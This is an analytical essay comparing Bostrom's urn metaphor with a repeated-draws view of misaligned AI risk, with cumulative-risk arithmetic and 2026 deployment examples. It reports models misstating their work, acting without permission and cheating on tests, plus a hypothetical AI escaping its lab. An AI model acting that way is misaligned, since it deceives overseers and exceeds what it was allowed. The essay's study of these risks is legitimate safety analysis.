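# Is Misaligned AI a Single Black Ball or a Series of Repeated Draws?

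## What are the two pictures of AI risk?

Companies train an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on tasks the developer has chosen. Nobody writes the model's goals into it directly, and it may turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment can be trivial, but the risk at issue here comes from systems capable enough for their goals to matter to civilization. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether inside the developer's company or with outside users.

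*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions three of researchers' hypotheses about how misalignment arises. Developers may reward the wrong thing. A model may learn a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations. A system with almost any goal may also find that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off help it achieve that goal. The report distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunction", an error that doesn't come from a misaligned goal, such as when older OpenAI models were asked about one very rare string of characters and explained the word "distribute" instead.

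Writers picture misaligned AI leading to disaster in two ways. Either humanity makes one fatal discovery, or developers take a long series of separate risks, any of which could go wrong.

### Bostrom's urn

The image of the fatal discovery comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial. Gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and Bostrom puts nuclear weapons among them. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines, so a method of training AI could be a ball, as could a finished product.

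Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, although some peoples have fallen to inventions made elsewhere, as the indigenous populations of the Americas did after Europeans learned to cross oceans in force. Bostrom credits luck for this record, since he sees no sign that anyone's technology policy was especially careful or wise. For example, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and physicists had no control over that. The nuclear case supports him well, but his wider claim about luck is harder to establish, because an urn with no black balls could have produced the same history as an urn with a few. He worries because humanity keeps drawing from the urn and "we can invent but we cannot un-invent."

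The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom uses that term for today's world order, which he says has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, and states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems between them when vital security interests are at stake. Third,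 motives are diverse. A great many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is roughly 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

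Bostrom deliberately sets his threshold for catastrophe below extinction. He wants to know when a danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to far stronger policing and world governance, and a catastrophe could do that without killing everyone. Writers on misaligned AI often mean something worse. Stix and colleagues reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent disasters on the scale of human extinction, and call events that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost, "bounded". Some bounded disasters would pass Bostrom's threshold and others would fall well short. A stated probability of "AI catastrophe" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which threshold applies.

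Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, since the devastation follows only if the default condition persists. He also allows that vulnerabilities can close. A period of danger begins when somebody discovers an easy way to cause great harm, and it may end when people develop an affordable defence. The colour of a ball thus depends partly on which balls people have already drawn and on how they govern themselves. The same discovery might be black if it came this decade and gray if it came fifty years later.

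The plain urn metaphor leaves this out, and Bostrom says that it has important limitations. He amends it when discussing the advice to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which nobody could follow if the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise. He supposes that the balls have different textures and that texture correlates with colour, so someone reaching into the urn can get some idea of a ball's colour before drawing it. Similarly, the tests that a developer runs on an AI model before release give some evidence of whether it is dangerous, but that evidence can mislead.

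He next imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls others along. For example, a cheaper way of training models would help both medical researchers and criminals. He also suggests a tubular urn, because some technologies have to come out before anyone can reach others; a society is unlikely to use both jet planes and flint axes. Finally, he replaces the single hand delicately exploring the urn with a throng of prospectors shoving their arms in, hoping for "gold and glory, and citations".

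Of the amendments, letting many people draw from the urn changes the picture most. Caution no longer depends on one person's judgement, because the most reckless or most mistaken person may decide for everybody. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that when many actors can each take a step on their own, the probability that somebody takes it approaches one as their number grows. An urn with many hands, linked balls and partial warnings already partly resembles the rival picture.

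### A series of draws

In the rival picture, several AI companies each train a succession of models as part of their ordinary business, use them internally, release some of them, and then give them new tools and wider authority. A draw is one decision to train, use or release a model that carries some chance of catastrophe. Some draws are more dangerous than others. Releasing a modest model that suggests recipes hardly counts as a draw, while using a much stronger model to run a company's AI research might be a serious gamble. Developers may also learn something from one draw about the next.

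Stix and colleagues offer a pessimistic version of the repeated-draws picture. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI systems into more sensitive work, with more tools and fewer restrictions, until society enters a "state of vulnerability". In that state, some system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and authority to cause loss of control if misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. Loss of control is still not inevitable, because the system may have no dangerous flaw, or safeguards may hold it in check. But its abilities, permissions and surroundings keep changing while it is in service, and after each change control could again be lost. Unless someone can guarantee that no trigger will ever occur, they conclude, "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

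Stix and colleagues make a theoretical argument and say that they are not estimating probabilities. Their further conclusion, that most pathways out of a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, therefore needs care. One pathway may be a thousand times likelier than another, so counting them does not show how likely loss of control is. They have good reason to think that some malfunction will occur over the years that a system is in service, but they do not establish the much stronger claim that it will be of the kind that ends human control. Dice are also an imperfect analogy, because a die has the same odds on every throw, whereas developers can test, repair or withhold a model between releases.

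OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bases its case for releasing models on that difference. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment. It thought people could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, so it initially held back its early model GPT-2. It now views the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and it releases each system partly to learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and holds that releasing a system "aids rather than opposes safety".

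Stix and colleagues see repeated gambles in the same series of releases that OpenAI sees as a way to learn. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its reading. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history and argued that its post subtly tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI itself cautions that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Iterative deployment also works only if the early failures are small enough to survive, and danger may not rise steadily even if usefulness does.

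Bostrom's later work on AI falls between the two pictures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a single launch, but he grants in a footnote that there may be no such moment, only a "continuous and distributed process" of advances and deployments. He also objects to writers who compare AI development to Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like the situation of a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and dying of the disease. His objection concerns what people stand to gain from taking the risk and doesn't address whether they face it once or many times.

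Bostrom's figures depend a good deal on how many times humanity faces the risk. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that the launch kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If later systems add a 1 per cent chance of universal death in every year after a successful launch, life expectancy falls from 1,400 years to about 93, and the highest acceptable risk at launch falls from 97 per cent to about 57. The structure of Bostrom's argument may carry over to more complicated deployments, as he expects, but the risk thresholds do not.

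If a series of draws ends badly, it ends in a catastrophe that can be dated. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a different problem that could also be grave. Harm builds up through widespread daily use, as repeated exposure and feedback shape people's beliefs and later choices, without any single event that clearly crosses a line.

### Where the pictures differ

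The two pictures differ most plainly over whether the danger lies in one event. If misaligned AI is a black ball, one discovery matters more than all the rest, whereas if it is a series of draws, the danger is spread over many decisions, none of which has to look alarming. The pictures overlap, because a black ball can do its damage through many separate events. In Bostrom's best-known example, a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, one discovery is followed by hundreds of separate attacks. Similarly, somebody could discover how to build very capable AI systems, and years of risky decisions about training and releasing them could follow.

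It also matters whether the draws share a cause. If ten companies use the same faulty training method, and the fault would show up at once, we learn nearly everything from the first model, and the other nine add little risk. A shared flaw like this makes a long series of draws much more like a single ball. If each model has its own faults instead, every release adds a new chance of failure, and a good result for one company is weak evidence about another.

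The pictures also differ on what people can learn or undo between draws. In the original urn, the black ball comes without warning and nobody can put it back. AI developers can study a model's failures before they train its successor, and they can shut down a model that runs only on their own servers. But they cannot recall a model once they have published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and shutting a model down does not erase the knowledge of how to build another.

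## What would the black ball be in the case of AI?

Anyone who calls misaligned AI a black ball has to say which invention the ball is. It could be the general method companies use to train large models, the ability to build an AI that could overpower humanity, or an individual model. Bostrom's wording helps us choose between these, because a black ball must do its damage "invariably or by default" and the exact version of his hypothesis concerns "a set of capabilities".

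### Three candidates for the ball

Developers have trained large models for years without destroying civilization. That record fits a gray ball better than a black one, but it can't rule out a slow black ball. Bostrom imagines a worse form of global warming, in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible harm and then temperatures suddenly rise. People living through the buildup could easily conclude that burning fuel was harmless. Training large models might be similar if developers need only more computing power and data to get from today's models to ones that could overpower humanity. If they also need a new idea, the method is more like a gray ball with a string tied to a darker one.

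The ability to build an AI that could overpower humanity fits Bostrom's phrase about capabilities much more closely. It doesn't matter which combination of algorithms, chips and data provides the ability, or whether anyone can say exactly when humanity acquired it.

Even so, this ability is not black by definition. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* points out that when an AI would succeed in taking over if it tried (that is, when it has a decisive strategic advantage), the outcome depends on how it makes its choices. The ability therefore makes devastation extremely likely only if somebody who has it is very likely to eventually build a system that chooses to take over. If researchers had already found a cheap and reliable way to give an AI the goals its developers intend, and every developer used it, the same ability would be gray, or even white. Bostrom wants protective technologies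 to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against, or at least soon enough afterward that other countermeasures, or luck, can cover the gap.

The essay also notes that even if humanity gets through the first such case safely, developers may go on to build an even more powerful AI that could also take over. One ability can therefore expose humanity to the same danger several times.

An individual model is the weakest candidate for the black ball. A finished product can be a ball, but deleting one company's model would leave the ability to build such models intact, roughly as dismantling one bomb leaves the knowledge of how to make bombs.

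In some cases this distinction would make no practical difference. Bostrom describes a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. He considers the chance of this negligible, but it illustrates a discovery that does all its damage the first time it is used. Similarly, if the first AI able to overpower humanity did so immediately, it would hardly matter whether we called the model or the ability behind it the black ball.

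### One discovery and hundreds of attacks

Bostrom's "easy nukes" example also separates a discovery from its uses. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which both reactors and bombs use. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also realised that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a bomb.

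Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Bostrom supposes that Szilard gets Albert Einstein's help and they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Physicists who have lost their jobs try to guess the reason for the ban, and some guess correctly. A few tell their colleagues to impress them. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret, and scientists in other countries discover it for themselves.

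So far there has been one discovery and no explosion. Then extortionists, nihilists, people with political grievances and people who want to see what would happen start destroying cities. After a few cities were destroyed, the government could probably win support for confiscating glass and batteries, but people would hide some of the batteries, and pieces of glass would lie around for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon their cities and live without electricity or glass, under a police force that may execute anyone caught with the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

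In this story, civilization falls because hundreds of people each destroy at least one city. Bostrom thinks this "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, by which the overall result of many independent chances tends to be close to the average. He also assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to do such a thing. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 potential attackers in a world of eight billion people. Nobody could say which of them would act, but it would be astonishing if none did. No single attacker has to be capable of destroying civilization, and Bostrom says that one person would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities without being caught. The attacks would not be fully independent, since he expects the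 first one to give other people the idea.

A black ball can therefore destroy civilization through many uses over time, none of which would be enough on its own. Someone who pictures AI risk as a series of draws can still accept that there is a black ball, because the draws may be those uses.

How many uses it takes to devastate civilization depends on how much harm each one does. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. If they produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not count as a black ball. If they produce a germ that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

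Training a leading AI model currently takes a large company, so on this scale AI is hard to use destructively. The ability to build such models would be a black ball only if each dangerous model could do enormous harm, or if the ability became far cheaper and more widespread. Writers who worry about misaligned AI usually have enormous harm in mind, so Bostrom's germ is a closer comparison than his bombs.

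The comparison is weaker on motives. Bostrom's bombers and germ-makers mean to cause harm, whereas a misaligned AI could cause a disaster that its developers were trying to avoid. The relevant numbers are then how many capable developers there are and how many risky models they build, and both are tiny beside eight billion. The law of large numbers gives much less certainty about a few dozen models than about the world's population. Disaster could still be very likely, but someone would have to show that each model carries a substantial risk, and the "easy nukes" example doesn't show that.

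### Launching before it is safe

Bostrom says little in the paper about the dangers of AI. He treats it as a potential weapon, listing it with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and other technologies that states might one day have strong incentives to use destructively, even though every state would be better off if none did. He comes closer to misalignment in footnote 29, where he discusses a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer could have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks.

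He attaches the footnote to a variation on the first nuclear test. In 1942 Edward Teller, a scientist working on the American bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the Trinity test of 1945 proved them right. But nuclear scientists miscalculated the size of the Castle Bravo explosion in 1954. They predicted 6 megatons, or at most 8, and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

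Bostrom imagines that careful calculations before the Trinity test had shown a 1 per cent chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have preferred to wait. But they would have feared that Hitler would not wait, and might have decided that the test was worth the risk if it made a Nazi monopoly on the bomb less likely.

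For Bostrom this is partly a failure of coordination. He has a separate category for pure bad luck, in which the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. With AI, every company might honestly judge a dangerous model to be safe, or each might suspect that its model is dangerous and launch it anyway because of what the others might do. Footnote 29 covers only the case in which companies suspect the danger and launch anyway.

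The 1 per cent example fits the vulnerable world hypothesis poorly. The hypothesis requires that devastation be extremely likely, and humanity would survive such a gamble 99 times out of 100. Bostrom can still call it a vulnerability, because for cases of this kind he requires only that powerful actors be able to devastate civilization and have incentives to use that ability, and he accepts that the harm need not be certain. But gambles of this size would make the hypothesis itself true only if people took a great many of them.

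One nuclear test would settle whether a bomb of that kind ignites the atmosphere. A successful AI launch is less conclusive, because the next model may differ from the last in ways that affect its safety. If so, developers could repeatedly face the choice described in footnote 29, and the black ball in that case would be the ability that keeps creating that choice.

Bostrom says that when the trouble comes from competition, one actor's caution may not help much. Caution is more useful against pure bad luck, but only if the careful actor is not followed by "an onrush of incautious actors" using the same technology, or if the world has become safer in the meantime.

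OpenAI had to make a much milder version of this choice in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

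This is an example of a leading company holding back a model despite having strong competitors, and it counts against any claim that competition always overrides caution. It is weaker evidence about the situation in footnote 29. As Pearl noted, the model doesn't seem to have developed a new tendency to go rogue, and holding back one flawed product is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up the lead in a race to superintelligence. OpenAI had also already taken one of the draws by training the model before it decided against a release.

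### Taking back a discovery and taking back a model

In "easy nukes", the discovery survives even the collapse of civilization. Survivors pass the knowledge down, and if they forget it, somebody will find it again once people resume nuclear physics. But people can delay a discovery. Bostrom has a good reply to the scientist who says that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery anyway. He argues that the scientist's work would be a waste of time and money if it didn't bring the discovery forward, and that if it does, even a month could matter, for example when a technology is dangerous until defences against it are ready.

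A company can take back a model much more easily, at least while the model runs only on computers that the company or its partners control. The clearest recent case involves OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which on 9 June 2026 released Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version of the same underlying model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026), whose program was sending Fable a short greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half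 hours after the order arrived.

The government was worried about misuse by people rather than misaligned goals, but a company would withdraw a misaligned model from its servers in much the same way. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, since it had objected to the order from the start. If the finding is right, shutting down Fable did not remove the ability that had alarmed the government. The shutdown also could not take back any answers that users had already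 received.

It did stop people from using the two models, and it gave Anthropic time to train an additional filter. The filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Bove (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that restoring access had effectively returned the industry to where it stood before the government stepped in. Bove also cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A company may keep a model running, even if it could easily switch it off, because it sees no good reason to stop.

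Customers can also make a withdrawal harder. OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o around the time it released GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to switch. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. This did not end the model's deployment, because outside developers could still build products on it through OpenAI's programming interface, and business and educational customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

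Both companies could restore a model after withdrawing it because they still had its weights. For the same reason, withdrawal fails once somebody else has the weights, whether the company published them or a thief copied them. Bostrom notes that a world that had forgotten how to build nuclear weapons would still be in danger if it had a stockpile of them. Copies of a dangerous model could likewise remain even if training new models were banned.

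A model might also resist being withdrawn. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* describes a hypothetical AI that escapes from the lab that built it and copies itself onto server farms in one country. Another AI later does the same elsewhere, without any contact between the two. Nothing in the accounts of Fable or GPT-4o suggests that either model tried to prevent its removal. Those cases show how quickly a cooperative company can cut off access to a model on servers it controls, but not how to remove one that has copied itself onto someone else's servers.

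## How does risk add up over many deployments?

If a developer correctly estimates the risk of one release at 1 per cent, the total risk from a hundred similar releases could be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on how the releases are related.

### The basic formula

Cumulative risk is the probability that catastrophe happens at least once over a whole series of draws. It's easiest to start from the chance that it never happens. If the first draw carries a risk of p₁, humanity survives it with probability 1 − p₁. It survives the first two with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and each further draw adds another factor. Cumulative risk is whatever remains:

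cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If two draws each carry a 10 per cent risk of destroying civilization, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. This is slightly less than the sum of the two risks, because the sum double-counts the 1 per cent chance that both draws would destroy civilization. When the risks are small and few, adding them is a good approximation.

The formula is exact if each p is the chance of catastrophe on that draw given that all the earlier draws went well. People tend to make one estimate in advance and use it for every draw. This works only if the draws are independent, so that a good result on one doesn't change the odds on the next.

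### Three worlds that start with the same risk

Imagine three worlds in which the first model carries a 1 per cent risk and developers take 100 draws in all.

If faults are separate, each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of 100 models causes one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the cumulative risk is about 63 per cent.

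In a world with a shared rate, every model carries the same unknown risk. Statisticians often describe an unknown rate with a beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over the values between 0 and 1. The curve called Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1 per cent. It puts about 63 per cent probability on rates below 1 per cent and about 5 per cent on rates above 3 per cent. If the true rate is p, humanity survives n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The height of the curve at p is 99(1 − p)⁹⁸, so the average survival probability over all possible rates is the integral of 99(1 − p)⁹⁸⁺ⁿ from 0 to 1, which equals 99/(99 + n). For 100 draws, the survival probability is 99/199, so the cumulative risk is about 50 per cent.

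The total is lower than 63 per cent because the dangerous draws are concentrated in the cases where the rate is high. In those cases, several of the hundred models might have been fatal, but only the first fatal one adds to the total. If the rate is low, all hundred may well be harmless. Each safe deployment is also some evidence that the rate is low, so if the first 99 are safe, the risk from the hundredth has fallen to about 0.5 per cent.

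In a hypothetical world, there is a 1 per cent chance that all developers' training methods share a defect that would make any resulting model destroy civilization immediately. The first model is fatal if the defect exists, and all 100 models are safe if it doesn't, so cumulative risk stays at 1 per cent however many models developers build.

| Number of draws | Separate faults | Shared unknown rate | Shared flaw |
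|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 1% |

A flaw shared by all models is the black ball case, because the first draw decides the outcome. This case isn't necessarily safer than repeated draws. If the chance of a fatal defect were 60 per cent, the first draw would carry all of that risk, and building fewer models wouldn't reduce it unless developers built none.

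The three worlds differ only in how far the models' failures have a common cause. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. They recommend representing these dependencies with methods used in other industries, such as Bayesian networks, which map how the probability of one event depends on others. The dependencies matter because, as the table shows, two analysts could agree that the next model carries a 1 per cent risk and still disagree by a factor of 63 about the risk from the next hundred.

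Real models probably have both shared and separate faults. Suppose half of the 1 per cent comes from a flaw that all models would share, and half from faults particular to each model. The risk over a hundred draws is then about 40 per cent. Even if nine tenths of the first model's risk comes from the shared flaw, the total is still about 10 per cent. Over a long series, separate faults can account for most of the total risk even if they add little to the risk of any one draw.

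One way to sort these cases is by the type of uncertainty involved. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance that no amount of study would remove, as with the toss of a fair coin, and epistemic when it comes from ignorance, as when we don't know whether a coin is fair. Touzet and colleagues think that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because there is little historical data and developers don't design a model's inner workings themselves.

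Whether the models' faults are independent matters more to how risk adds up than whether our uncertainty is epistemic. If the models might all share one flaw, we are ignorant of a single fact, and the risk doesn't grow each time we rely on it. But we could also be ignorant of a hundred separate facts, one for each model, and then the risk accumulates exactly as it would over a hundred coin tosses.

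Taken literally, Bostrom's urn is worse than any of the three worlds. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". Risk behaves this way when people draw balls without putting them back. If an urn holds 100 balls and one is black, the first draw carries a 1 per cent risk, each safe draw raises the risk of the next, and anyone who empties the urn is certain to find the black ball. AI would fit this model if developers were working through a limited list of training methods, one of which was sure to be fatal.

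### When the danger falls or rises

Developers hope to learn from each model how to make the next one safer. If they learn quickly, a long series needn't be very dangerous. Suppose the first draw carries a 1 per cent risk and each later draw is half as risky as the one before. Cumulative risk then stays under 2 per cent, even if the series never ends.

With slower learning, the total is higher. If each draw is only a tenth less risky than the last, cumulative risk levels off at about 9.5 per cent. Cumulative risk stays clear of certainty only if the individual risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the second draw has half the risk of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on, the sum is not finite. The total is only about 5 per cent after 100 draws and about 13 per cent after a million, but it would eventually approach certainty.

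The risk could also rise, because each new model may be more capable of serious harm. The next table shows what happens if the risk doubles with every draw, from 1 per cent to 32 per cent.

| Draw | Risk if humanity gets this far | Chance that catastrophe happens on this draw | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 7.5% | 14.3% |
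| 5 | 16% | 13.7% | 28.0% |
| 6 | 32% | 23.0% | 51.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the total risk comes from the last two draws. Developers who stopped after the fourth draw would have run a risk of about 14 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for those who went on to the sixth. A series like this resembles a single black ball because most of the danger lies in one or two decisions near the end, but the earlier draws still carry some risk and may give some warning.

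The doubling can't go on for long. A seventh draw would carry a 64 per cent risk, and an eighth would carry 128 per cent, which is impossible. So a steep rise in danger ends fairly soon, because people make the models safer or stop building them, or because one of the models destroys civilization.

### When several developers can each decide

Who takes the draws matters a great deal if developers disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose five developers could each launch a model that nobody should launch, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one launches.

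Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. As with an urn that many people can draw from, the most optimistic person makes the decision, so even if four developers correctly decide to wait, a fifth can still mistakenly deploy. That person needn't be selfish or careless. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, the scientist who publishes the secret may believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

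The 41 per cent is the chance of a reckless launch, not the chance of a catastrophe. If each reckless launch had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, the five developers together would create a risk of about 5 per cent. To bring the chance of a reckless launch back down to 10 per cent, each developer would have to cut its chance of error to about 2 per cent.

The five developers' decisions may also not be independent. If they all rely on the same safety test, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that anybody launches moves back towards 10 per cent. But when the test is wrong, all five may launch. Competition also links their decisions, because a developer that sees a rival launch may decide there is no longer much point in waiting.

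Differences in caution between developers also matter. If nine developers each create a 0.1 per cent risk and one creates a 10 per cent risk, the total risk is 10.8 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the least cautious developer, so making the other nine perfectly safe would only reduce the total to 10 per cent.

### How many draws did developers take in 2026?

In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted eight flagship models released by Anthropic and six by OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September. Ten leading Chinese developers released at least 28 more. That makes at least 42 flagship models in 265 days, or about one every six days, without counting Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from releasing a major model every 73 days in 2023 to every 18 days in 2026.

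Releases often came close together. In the first three days of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google, OpenAI and a university in Abu Dhabi all released models, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which cites CNBC. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, partly because people had returned from their summer holidays. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on 22 September. Google then sped up too, and its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

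These sources name or count at least 15 developers. If each had a 10 per cent chance of a reckless launch, the chance of at least one such launch would be 79 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for five developers. The 79 per cent figure is probably too high, since not all of them can build models as strong as the leaders'.

At the rate of the Chinese tally, developers would release about 58 flagship models in a year. If each carried an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the risk for the year would be about 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be under 6 per cent. Nobody has measured the actual risk per model, and for many of these models it may be practically zero.

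The number of releases is also a poor measure of the number of draws, because many releases are small changes to existing models. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored only one point more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, and cost about 17 per cent less per task. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late September as mid-tier and cheaper. If a stronger model is already in use without disaster, a cheaper one of similar ability probably adds little risk, unless its lower price leads people to use it for many more things. Separate products can also share one underlying model, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

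In other ways the count is too low. It leaves out models that developers use internally but never release, and it would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI trained and then withheld. It also omits decisions to give an existing model new tools or more authority. The number of draws in 2026 may therefore have been much smaller or much larger than the number of launches.

*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web hosting company Vercel in which a model has a half-life in use of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If the newest models from several companies had the same flaw, a large share of users could be exposed to it before anyone had studied those models for long.

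### Do different models share their flaws?

Researchers can't directly test whether models share a flaw that would destroy civilization, but they can test whether models share smaller flaws. The best studied of these is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching desired results. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes reward hacking as a difficult problem for these developers. If the scoring is imperfect, training can also reward shortcuts. Developers who use similar training methods could therefore produce models with similar flaws without copying from each other.

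In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and because it could miss cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

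The models broke the rules in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The results suggest that models from several developers share a weakness, but it may not have a single cause, because different faults could lead to cheating on the same tasks.

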